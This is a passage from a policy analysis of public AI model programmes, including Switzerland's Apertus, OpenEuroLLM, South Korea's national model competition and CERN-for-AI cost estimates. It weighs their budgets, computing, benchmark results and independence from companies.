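| Knowledge in many languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 |

Meta trained a Llama 3.1 model of the same size as Apertus on about as much text, so a shortage of computing in the main training run does not explain the gap between them. Before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, Apertus scored 67.5 on general language tests and Llama scored 67.3, but Llama was already ahead on factual knowledge, by 66.7 to 58.9.

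Much of the gap probably comes from that later training. Most rival developers had also trained their models on problems with checkable answers, which improves mathematics and coding, and the Apertus team had not yet done this. Openness alone doesn't explain the gap well, since OLMo 2 is fully open and less than half the size, yet scored 13 points higher on reasoning. However, OLMo 2 concentrates on English, so the Swiss team's choice of languages may have lowered Apertus's score. Respecting website owners' wishes seems to have had less effect. When members of the project tested this on small models, the models did almost as well on general knowledge but worse on specialised subjects such as medicine.

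Training Apertus also took a lot of computation because the model uses all of its parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, a much stronger model released in December 2024 that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Martin Jaggi, one of the Apertus project's leaders, said in an interview with the IT firm ti&m that the next full version would adopt a design like V3's.

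Jaggi also thinks fully open models are a few months behind open-weight ones. That looks optimistic for Apertus itself, which scored well below a Llama model nine months older. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that builds products with Apertus, put the first version about two years behind the best American models, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

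### The successor and its users

In July 2026 the same three leaders released Apertus 1.5, which also processes images and audio. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* explains that the team continued training the existing models, using another two trillion tokens for the larger one. That is only about 13 percent more text. The Zurich agency Liip tested the new version in a search tool that answers questions about the city, alongside GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in an OpenAI family released the same month. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* describes following instructions as a clear weakness of the first version and a focus of the update. Liip told Ibrahim that the new version gives more useful answers and has narrowed the gap with commercial models. But it still lags behind them, especially in making sure the available sources support every part of an answer.

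People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, although downloads are weak evidence of use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments. AI Singapore adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages because it could see exactly what data had gone into it. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

The project still depends on companies in some ways. Alps uses Nvidia chips, the training software builds on Nvidia's, and the team needed suppliers' help to fix faults that crashed its training runs. The team also had no direct feedback from everyday users until September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its assistant (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). Commercial labs learn a great deal from their users, so Proton could influence which faults the team fixes first, but it has no control over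 the computer, the data or the release of the model.

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss project Apertus, said in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project was not about competing with companies' frontier models. This modest aim makes it harder for a company to overtake it. Apertus is more exposed to competition from other Swiss researchers for public computing, because it uses a significant share of the country's supply and not everyone agrees that it should.

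### OpenEuroLLM

The European Union funds a much larger consortium, OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years, including €20.6 million from the EU. The project also gets computing time on EuroHPC's machines, which is not counted in that budget. It plans fully open models for all the EU's official languages and several others, with final versions due by 2028.

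OpenEuroLLM's budget, divided equally, would give each organisation about €620,000 a year, enough for a handful of researchers. The partnership gives the project access to language experts and computers across Europe, but the partners must agree on data, design and priorities. Apertus, by contrast, had a core team of 17 at two universities. When OpenEuroLLM began, one of its two leaders was Peter Sarlin, who had founded Silo AI and sold it to AMD. A chip maker's subsidiary therefore had a senior role in a public programme, though the other partners and the commitment to openness limit what any one company could do with the programme.

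The separate EuroLLM project suggests that a smaller European group can do well. Its developers, a translation company and several universities, also used EuroHPC computers. In tests by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, an early version of EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter model scored 53.0 on mathematics and coding, almost as high as the Apertus model three times its size.

### Britain's two laboratories outside the race

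In June 2026 UKRI announced two university laboratories that will share up to £60 million. University College London leads SOFAIR, which will develop open-source AI for widely available hardware. The University of Edinburgh, a partner in the laboratory, says this hardware includes ordinary consumer computers. Oxford leads BOLD, which will research how AI could learn without vast central computing, including in robots and in systems that work alongside people.

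UKRI had planned to fund one laboratory with £40 million, so each of the two can expect less than that. Each started with about £8 million, and the rest depended on an assessment in autumn 2026. Each must spend £2 million on supporting at least ten doctoral students. If the laboratories spent all £60 million on computing, they could buy about 31 million GPU-hours, less than a third of what a frontier training run probably needs, so UKRI is right not to have them compete on scale.

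The laboratories are betting that companies neglect other approaches. Arrow's analysis of monopoly partly supports this, because a company that has spent tens of billions on data centres gains less than a newcomer would from a method that makes them unnecessary. Its engineers, software and chips are also suited to present designs, so an unfamiliar design will look worse at first even if it has more potential. A university group can work on such a design for several years without a product.

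But companies do work on some kinds of efficiency, because a model that needs fewer operations saves them money, which they can use to train a better one. DeepSeek produced V3 despite limited access to the best American chips. The laboratories' case is stronger for research on quite different ways of learning than for research on cheaper versions of today's models.

If either laboratory succeeds, companies could copy its work quickly, especially since both plan to release open-source tools. If a new method cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of ten, a laboratory with two million GPU-hours could do what now takes 20 million. A company with 200 million that copied the method could do what now takes two billion, still 100 times as much as the laboratory.

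The laboratory would still have gained something, because it could afford many experiments for the first time. The company's advantage would also shrink if the method worked well on scattered ordinary computers and gained little from a large data centre. If the aim is cheap, open AI for British hospitals and small businesses, copying by companies helps, because they would spread the method faster than two universities could.

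Copying does more damage to UKRI's other aim, a stronger national position in AI. An open method gives Britain a lead only until others learn it. After that, the advantage is mainly the people who understand the method well, and companies can hire them. UKRI also wants both laboratories to create spin-out companies. These could keep the skills in Britain, but a foreign company could buy the spin-outs, as AMD bought Silo AI.

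### South Korea's competition

South Korea pays companies to build models and has made them compete for the support. It launched its national project in June 2025 with a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The science ministry chose five company-led teams and planned to narrow them to two.

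In January 2026 the ministry eliminated teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver's model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen models, which it considered incompatible with an independent national model. The ministry then changed its rules to admit another team, and the start-up Motif won the place.

Motif was eliminated in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*), although its model had the best result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests, and was the highest-ranked model from outside the United States and China.

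| Team | Index score | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

This could happen because the index counted for 25 of the 100 points, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to four. The remaining points were split between a Korean set of tests (15), experts' opinions (35) and users' opinions (25). The best and worst teams differed by 2.4 points with the experts and five with the users, so a team that came last with both groups could lose more than four points to a rival. The ministry said Motif's model was less usable in practice.

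*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected to its elimination and asked for detailed scores. The ministry said it limited what it published to avoid harming companies. Secrecy was a particular problem because the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had led LG AI Research before joining the government. That does not mean he influenced the scores, but publishing them would have been the easiest way to show he had not.

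A government can reasonably prefer a model that its hospitals and offices will use over one that does well on tests, but that preference conflicts with the original target of coming within 5 percent of the world's best. The three surviving models scored 66 to 79 percent of what Motif's did on the index, so they cannot have met that target.

Each surviving team receives about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months, or roughly 4.4 million chip-hours. These chips are newer and faster than those used for Apertus. The official estimate is 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026).

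### From a competition to shares

The Korean government soon concluded that this was too little. In October 2026 it announced a second project, worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), to begin in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That is almost $290,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, buildings or running costs. The other 800 billion won, about $590 million, would buy training data, whereas the Apertus team used only already public data.

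The South Korean government plans to take shares in return for its investment so that the public can receive part of any profit, and participating companies must match its money. Single companies, consortia and special purpose companies may apply, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). The government plans to choose the lead developer by competitive tender after parliament votes on the budget in December.

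Companies' progress clearly influenced the change. Officials cited Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, as a sign that global competition had entered a new phase. Companies in the existing project also told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooled resources. ARIA also responded to companies' progress, but it did so by leaving a field to them, while South Korea spent more and partnered with them more closely.

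The older competition continues, with two finalists due to be chosen in February, but it now focuses more on models for particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes a professor who doubts that anyone would use the finalists' models if the new project produced a better one. Bae answers that many industries need cheaper, faster or more secure models instead of the largest ones. That could be true, though most developers of general models also sell small versions. The finalists may choose to join the new project, so the government could end up paying them to replace their own earlier work.

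### Japan, India and Canada

In February 2024, Japan's economy ministry began GENIAC, a programme that pays part of developers' computing costs and organises events where they share what they have learned. The first round supported 10 projects, and later rounds supported 20 and 24. Many participants rented computers from American cloud companies, so some of the public money also increased their use of foreign suppliers.

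The models built with GENIAC support differ in openness. A University of Tokyo group allows commercial use of its Tanuki model, while Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, released its 100-billion-parameter PLaMo model for non-commercial use only. In 2024 the company reported that PLaMo was competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tasks, but GPT-4 was by then more than a year old, and PLaMo was less impressive outside Japanese. GENIAC divides its support among many small teams, which makes it less vulnerable to the failure of any one company but leaves no team with enough computing power for a frontier model.

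India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission offers developers subsidised chips, and its call for proposals allowed both grants and investment in return for shares. The start-up Sarvam AI received access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. That is nearly 18 million GPU-hours, three times what the main Apertus training run used.

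In May 2025, Sarvam put out its first prominent release after being selected, an adaptation of a French open-weight model. Critics asked why a national champion had not trained a model from scratch. In February 2026 the company presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained itself, and it later published their weights. The mission also supports BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. This has an advantage over paying companies alone, because India would still have a university team with experience of training models if Sarvam were sold or changed its plans.

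Canada concentrated its support on one company, Cohere, a Toronto developer of models for businesses. In December 2024 it offered Cohere up to C$240 million for computing in a new Canadian data centre, which an American company, CoreWeave, was to run. Cohere publishes the parameters of some models but normally requires payment for commercial use. Its models have generally been less capable than the best American models of the time, and its business depends more on privacy and on letting customers run the models themselves.

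The subsidy gives Cohere a reason to keep some work in Canada, but it doesn't let the government choose research topics. In August 2025 Cohere and the government also signed a memorandum on using AI in public services. That made the government a possible customer as well as a funder, much like Britain's technology department in its agreements with AI companies.

### China's route from public institutes to companies

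Chinese companies that now build leading open-weight models grew partly out of public research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit, opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Wu Dao used only some of its parameters at a time, so the comparison overstated its advantage, but few groups had trained anything as large.

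Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, led the Wu Dao project. His research group had already spun off a company, Zhipu, in 2019. The university and Zhipu built GLM-130B together, with Zhipu paying for the computing, and released its parameters in 2022. Among other Wu Dao researchers, Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and Liu Zhiyuan co-founded ModelBest, which makes small models for phones and other devices.

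City governments also became investors. In March 2025 alone, state-backed funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Companies absorbed much of the Wu Dao project when its leaders and line of work moved into them. The Chinese state lost less control than most states would have, because it owns shares in some of the firms and has many other ways to influence them. Researchers elsewhere also benefited, because DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have published the parameters of very capable models. South Korea now says its frontier project must compete with China's open models.

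BAAI continued in a different role. It has released open tools for searching text, models that combine images and language, and software for running AI on Chinese chips. It no longer leads China in large language models, but it has kept its own staff and can work on things that are useful to many companies without being profitable for any one of them. In effect, it handed over the later stages of a line of research and returned to earlier ones, which is roughly the division of labour that is optimal in the Aghion-Dewatripont-Stein model.

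### What governments receive from companies

Company control is part of the plan in these five countries, so it would be unfair to count it as a failure. It is better to judge the programmes by what the public gets in return.

| Programme | Main public support | Open release | Shares for the state | Other return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, competition | Chips for each team | Parameters of the first models | None | Models for industry and public services |
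| South Korea, frontier project | 4.7 trillion won | Not yet fixed | Planned | Part of any profit |
| Japan, GENIAC | Part of computing costs | Varies by project | None | Shared know-how |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised chips | Parameters of Sarvam's models | Possible | Models for Indian languages |
| Canada, Cohere | Up to C$240 million | Some models, mostly non-commercial | None announced | Computing and jobs in Canada |
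| China, Zhipu | Investment by state funds | Parameters of many models | Yes | Local offices and industry |

Open release protects public researchers best, but it is also the return a company can most easily stop giving, because a promise about one model does not cover the next. The American Genesis-Science-1 project has the same weakness.

Shares can repay taxpayers if the company succeeds, but they rarely give researchers freedom. Quebec's shares in Element AI, for example, gave it no say over research. A shareholder may have reason to oppose openness, because a company that gives its model away might earn less. South Korea could avoid this conflict by setting the terms of release before it invests.

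Jobs and local data centres are valuable, but their benefit is easy to overstate because the company might have created some of them anyway. Public researchers would gain more from a contractual right to use the chips. If South Korea reserved a tenth of its planned 10,000 chips for universities, they would get almost nine million chip-hours a year, and the company would keep 9,000 chips.

### Which features go with independence

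Of the programmes that have produced a large model, Apertus has kept the most control over its own direction. A public centre owns its computer, two universities employ its leaders, and the project publishes enough for another group to continue the work. Its goal also doesn't require it to match commercial labs. BLOOM had a public computer too and was almost as open, but it had no permanent employer, and its team dispersed. BAAI had permanent staff. It lost its position in large models but can still choose other work.

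This pattern suggests that a lasting employer matters at least as much as a computer, but the evidence is very weak. Apertus has all of these features at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Switzerland is also rich, pays its academics well and has two of Europe's strongest technical universities.

A public programme may also stay independent because its model is weak. Companies have less reason to hire a team or buy its work when its model is well behind theirs. Wu Dao's leaders and BLOOM's engineers were attractive to investors and start-ups because few people at the time had trained very large models. The Apertus team might attract the same interest if its next version were much better.

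The choice of cases is another problem, because a failed programme may leave only its funding announcement, while a successful one publishes a model, a technical report and a list of users. If ten programmes owned their computers and nine closed without releasing anything, the survivor would still look like evidence that owning a computer helps. Programmes that quietly handed their staff to companies are also easy to miss.

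Most of these programmes are under three years old. Apertus has been public for 15 months, South Korea's frontier project has not started, and the British laboratories have had less than six months. A five-year programme can look independent in its second year because its first grant has not run out. Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, will be a harder test than version 1.5, because the team will need another large share of Alps and enough experienced people to train a new model from scratch.

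## What feasibility studies say about larger public AI laboratories

The Apertus team and Britain's two new university laboratories have chosen not to compete with commercial frontier models. Others want governments to build a public laboratory big enough to compete. Nobody has built one yet, so most of the evidence comes from feasibility studies, which estimate a laboratory's cost and propose rules for running it.

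These studies are useful because they give specific numbers, and a reader can change one and see how the total changes. But the estimates are untested. A study can estimate that a laboratory needs 3,000 staff without showing that 3,000 suitable people would come. The studies are also usually written by people who want the laboratory to exist.

### The "CERN for AI" proposals

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. In 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed pooling Europe's AI resources in a similar way. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" then ranged in cost from €25 billion to €110 billion, according to *CERN for AI*, written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The laboratory they propose would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, with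 3,000 staff and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which combines two AI chips with an ordinary processor.

Juijn and colleagues propose three to ten research programmes on neglected ways of making AI trustworthy, rather than trying to beat American companies at their own methods. They argue that companies mostly copy one another and so are likely to fail in the same way. One of their examples, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, has since cancelled its largest planned award because companies were progressing so fast. Juijn and colleagues also argue that a small investment would probably lose money, but they illustrate this with a graph of invented numbers.

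A second study, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposes rules for how such a laboratory would be funded and governed. Some programmes would fund outside researchers, as ARIA does, and others would employ teams in-house, especially for work with security risks. At least a quarter of the money and computing would go to basic research. A board of political representatives from the member countries would appoint the director and approve major releases, with votes partly weighted by what each country pays. Companies could advise the board but not vote.

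Companies would have more influence through money. They could pay for particular programmes, or contribute staff and data, in return for part of the intellectual property. They could also license models that were too risky to release openly, and rent spare computing time. After the American funding cuts that Babina and colleagues studied, private sponsors claimed more of the results. The laboratory could therefore lose control of some of its research even if its board remained under public control. Limiting the share of any programme that companies may fund would reduce this risk.

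Petropoulos and colleagues describe the blueprint, the product of five months' work, as a starting point.

### The budget at current prices

The original budget is detailed enough to check. Its stated assumptions reproduce the €31.5 billion total, but they give about €0.9 billion for electricity, not the published €1.5 billion. This difference is roughly offset by networking, which comes out higher than published.

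Nvidia sells these superchips in racks of 36, so the laboratory would need about 5,556 racks. The budget implies about €3 million per rack, excluding the cost of connecting the racks to each other. That figure was reasonable for GB200 racks, which Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts at $2.8 million to $3.4 million each. Racks of its successor, the GB300, cost just under $5 million in recent small orders and about $5.7 million installed, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). They also draw 132 to 140 kilowatts each, so the laboratory would need about 756 megawatts instead of the planned 470.

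Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of buildings and other infrastructure at $14 million per megawatt of server power.

Pay has risen as well. The original budget allows €500,000 a year per employee, roughly five times an average American computer science professor's salary. But OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*), and its research scientists also earn base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 (Shibu 2026, *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*). The reworked budget assumes that 1,000 of the 3,000 staff would need $1.8 million a year and the rest €500,000, with dollars converted at $1.15 to the euro.

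| Three-year cost | Original | Reworked |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | €18.0 billion | €27.5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €9.2 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | €7.7 billion |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €1.4 billion |
| Other running costs | €1.0 billion | €1.0 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | €46.8 billion |

The new total is almost 50% higher. It leaves out storage and the main switches between racks, but a large buyer would also get a discount. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $4 million per GB300 rack for the biggest cloud companies. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

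| Assumption | Lower value | Total | Higher value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of superchips | 100,000 | €27.8 billion | 400,000 | €85.0 billion |
| Price of a rack before installation | $4 million | €42.0 billion | $6.5 million | €54.1 billion |
| Staff on $1.8 million a year | None | €43.6 billion | All 3,000 | €53.2 billion |
| Electricity per kilowatt-hour | €0.05 | €46.4 billion | €0.15 | €48.4 billion |

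The total cost depends most on the number of chips. Using 10 percent more chips raises it by about 8 percent, compared with 6 percent for the same rise in installed rack prices and less than 2 percent for pay. Pay could still decide whether the laboratory succeeds, because the laboratory has to attract people who can train large models on those chips. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that the most sought-after researchers can earn over $30 million a year.

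Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips to be competitive with leading companies by 2026. That would equal about a million H100s, or 70 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI predicted for the largest data centre of 2026. But according to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. EuroHPC took ten months from proposal to operation, and very large data centres take at least a year to build. If the new laboratory took 22 months in all, the capacity of the largest data centre would grow about ninefold in that time.

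The spending would continue after three years, because AI chips last about four years and then need replacing. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $13 billion if its hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A 756-megawatt site would therefore cost roughly $5 billion to $10 billion a year, excluding researchers' pay.

### How far the CERN comparison holds

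CERN's equipment lasts much longer. Its main collider started up in 2008 and still runs. CERN says a proposed successor would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, mostly from its regular annual budget, and its council expects to decide around 2028 whether to build it. Physicists can wait that long because no company is building a collider to find the same particles first.

No company competes with CERN for physicists by offering a bigger collider. Physicists can leave for higher pay in finance or software, but they have to give up particle physics. An AI researcher who leaves a public laboratory for a company can keep working on the same subject, often with more computing power. In the Aghion-Dewatripont-Stein model's terms, CERN can offer both freedom and the best equipment, while a public AI laboratory might offer only freedom.

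CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff, and most of the physicists who use its machines work for universities. Juijn and colleagues misdescribe this when they write that CERN employs some 70 percent of the world's leading particle physicists. The university physicists take their skills and data home, so losing one team does not end the research. A public AI laboratory could copy this arrangement by giving university groups long-term use of its computers, which would also spread the risk of losing staff to a company.

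CERN's stability also comes from a treaty among its member states. Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty as too slow and recommend a Joint Undertaking, the type of EU body that runs EuroHPC. A Joint Undertaking can accept money from companies and, in theory, pay competitive salaries. But EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring rules, and the EU's auditors found that it had recruited only 21 more people, for a total of 36. A public AI laboratory would have to hire about 80 times as many specialists.

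The comparison with CERN is more useful as an argument for sharing costs than as a guide to whether governments can keep up with companies that want the same people and chips. CERN shows that governments can jointly pay for a large scientific machine for decades and publish what they learn.

### What Europe has funded so far

The EU's nearest equivalent is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a "virtual institute" that links existing institutions. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) says the Commission envisioned it as a "CERN for AI". The pilot began in November 2025 with €107 million, about a three-hundredth of what Juijn and colleagues proposed. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* says a further €600 million will support access to the planned gigafactories.

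Much of RAISE is meant to help other sciences use AI. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* lists only €17 million for the pilot on AI research itself, and that money will go to a consortium of leading institutes. In June 2026 the Commission was still recruiting RAISE's academic advisory board (*Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). It plans to develop RAISE further, with companies involved, under the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

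Critics disagree about what is wrong. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* calls for a real pan-European research centre instead. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, objected to "reinventing the wheel" and wanted to build on EuroHPC, according to Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025). His approach would be cheaper and quicker and would suit research that needs moderate computing, but it would not create a single team that could train a frontier model.

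On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative, which is closer to such a team. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it will be a public-private laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding, due to open in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes it as open and non-profit, with 100 million GPU-hours a year to study new designs such as models of the physical world.

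That equals the computing power of about 11,400 GPUs running all year, or 3 percent of the number in the Juijn proposal. A single frontier training run in 2026 probably needs at least that much computing. The new laboratory could therefore test new designs at a useful scale but would struggle to match the largest models. Its independence will depend partly on what the companies receive in return for their money.

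### Public AI and the Manhattan Project

Supporters of "public AI" put ownership and access ahead of size. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), call for AI systems that the US government funds, owns and operates, alongside stricter regulation of companies. Other proposals would let non-profits run the service. An organisation called Public AI, which offers access to Apertus, has relied on computers donated by national and industry partners, so a public service can also depend on companies.

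Unlike a research laboratory, a service needs more computing for every new user, which adds to its cost. Demand also varies through the day, and idle chips raise the cost of each useful hour. Data Gravity estimates that an hour of useful work on a GB300 chip costs $2.56 if the chips are busy 90 percent of the time and $3.84 if they are busy 60 percent. A public service could fill quiet hours with research jobs. It also would not need a frontier model, since many public services can use a cheaper one.

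In the United States, the most ambitious calls invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to reach artificial general intelligence first. President Trump, in a letter to his science adviser printed in *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), also cites the Manhattan Project as a model of American achievement.

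The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. That is close to the original CERN for AI budget and about a fifth of what Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division together planned to spend in 2025. A project that took the same share of today's American economy would cost more like $250 billion, enough to compete with any company.

The organisation would differ even more than the cost. During the war the government owned the bomb plants, chose the goal and was the only customer. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants under contract. The commission's plan would give long contracts to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, which already own the models and employ the experts. Unless the contracts gave the government the results and the ability to continue without the companies, it would pay for a national project that they controlled.

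### The NSF X-Labs

X-Labs, a new kind of laboratory, have moved beyond a feasibility study. In 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for these independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, which work outside traditional institutions and receive money as they reach agreed milestones. NSF funds them through flexible contracts called Other Transactions. These are exempt from the usual grant rules, including the Bayh-Dole Act's rules on inventions, so each agreement has to settle who owns the results. NSF says it aims to produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment".

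X-Labs resemble a proposal by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* (2025).

| | Watney's proposal | NSF's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million to $50 million a year for each of at least 20 laboratories | $1.5 billion over ten years in total |
| Payment | Seven-year flexible grants, with milestones for laboratories that build tools | Milestone payments |
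| Renewal | At most 70 percent of laboratories | Multiyear awards |
| Main purpose | Basic science, tools, and new ways to choose research | Technology platforms that private investors can expand |

Watney's plan would cost $200 million to $1 billion a year, while NSF's averages $150 million. The change in purpose matters more for independence than the smaller budget does. Watney wanted some laboratories to choose their own questions, with the government deciding whom to fund based on the people involved. NSF has adopted something closer to his plan for tool builders, which could have included non-profit AI laboratories like the early OpenAI.

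Milestones protect the public from paying for work that is never delivered, but they suit slow-moving fields better than AI. If a company reached a milestone first, an X-Lab would have to finish redundant work to get paid or persuade NSF to change the agreement. ARIA was not bound by such an agreement when it dropped its machine-learning plan. NSF could let teams replace a milestone once a year without losing their funding.

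The first two X-Lab topics are scientific instruments and quantum systems, so the programme does not yet test a public laboratory for frontier AI. Even if NSF spent the whole yearly average of $150 million on computing, it could buy only 60 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each. NSF intends private investors to take over the platforms. If they do, the public loss will depend on whether the agreement keeps the data and methods open.

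X-Labs also face pressure from the government that created them. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* points to the proposed cut to NSF's budget and a draft rule that would let agencies end awards that no longer fit their priorities. It also reports that the strategy requires grant recipients to share costs with a private funder or a state or local government. If that requirement applied to X-Labs, companies could gain influence well before a platform was ready to sell.

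### Arguments for and against a large laboratory

The best argument for a large public laboratory is that it could do research companies have reason to avoid, such as tests that might delay a product. The laboratory would need protection from the government as well as from companies, as the Alan Turing Institute's experience shows. Shared ownership would help, as it has for the Protein Data Bank. But each government involved may want jobs and data centres at home, and Juijn and colleagues warn that spreading the computers over many countries would make training inefficient.

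A public laboratory could also improve outside scrutiny. Staff who had trained a frontier model would be better at judging companies' claims, and could publish their failed experiments as the Apertus team did. However, Juijn and colleagues would restrict access to the most capable models and the most sensitive research, to keep them from criminals and foreign spies, which would limit public scrutiny where it is most needed. The proposed laboratory would also assess other developers' models while building its own. Britain has separated those jobs, which seems better.

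For safety research, the strongest case for a larger public laboratory is that it could study how dangerous abilities emerge during large training runs, which few companies will let outsiders control. But a laboratory that kept pace with the frontier would also be another developer of potentially dangerous systems.

The hardest risk to judge is that larger public laboratories would make states race each other faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and invite sabotage. The original Manhattan Project gives this argument some support, since the United States began it out of fear of a German bomb that turned out to be far from completion. But governments already react to companies, as South Korea's did. A laboratory that several countries owned and that published its safety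 work would probably add little to the race, while a secret national project to reach superhuman AI first could add a great deal.

Slow procurement and waste are the strongest objections to building at frontier scale. Juijn and colleagues reply that a failed laboratory could rent out its computers. But if governments took three years to recognise the failure, there would be little time left to recover the cost of chips that last four years. A smaller laboratory with a few thousand chips could still study neglected methods and train researchers. Late delivery would harm it less because its work would not depend on matching the largest company.
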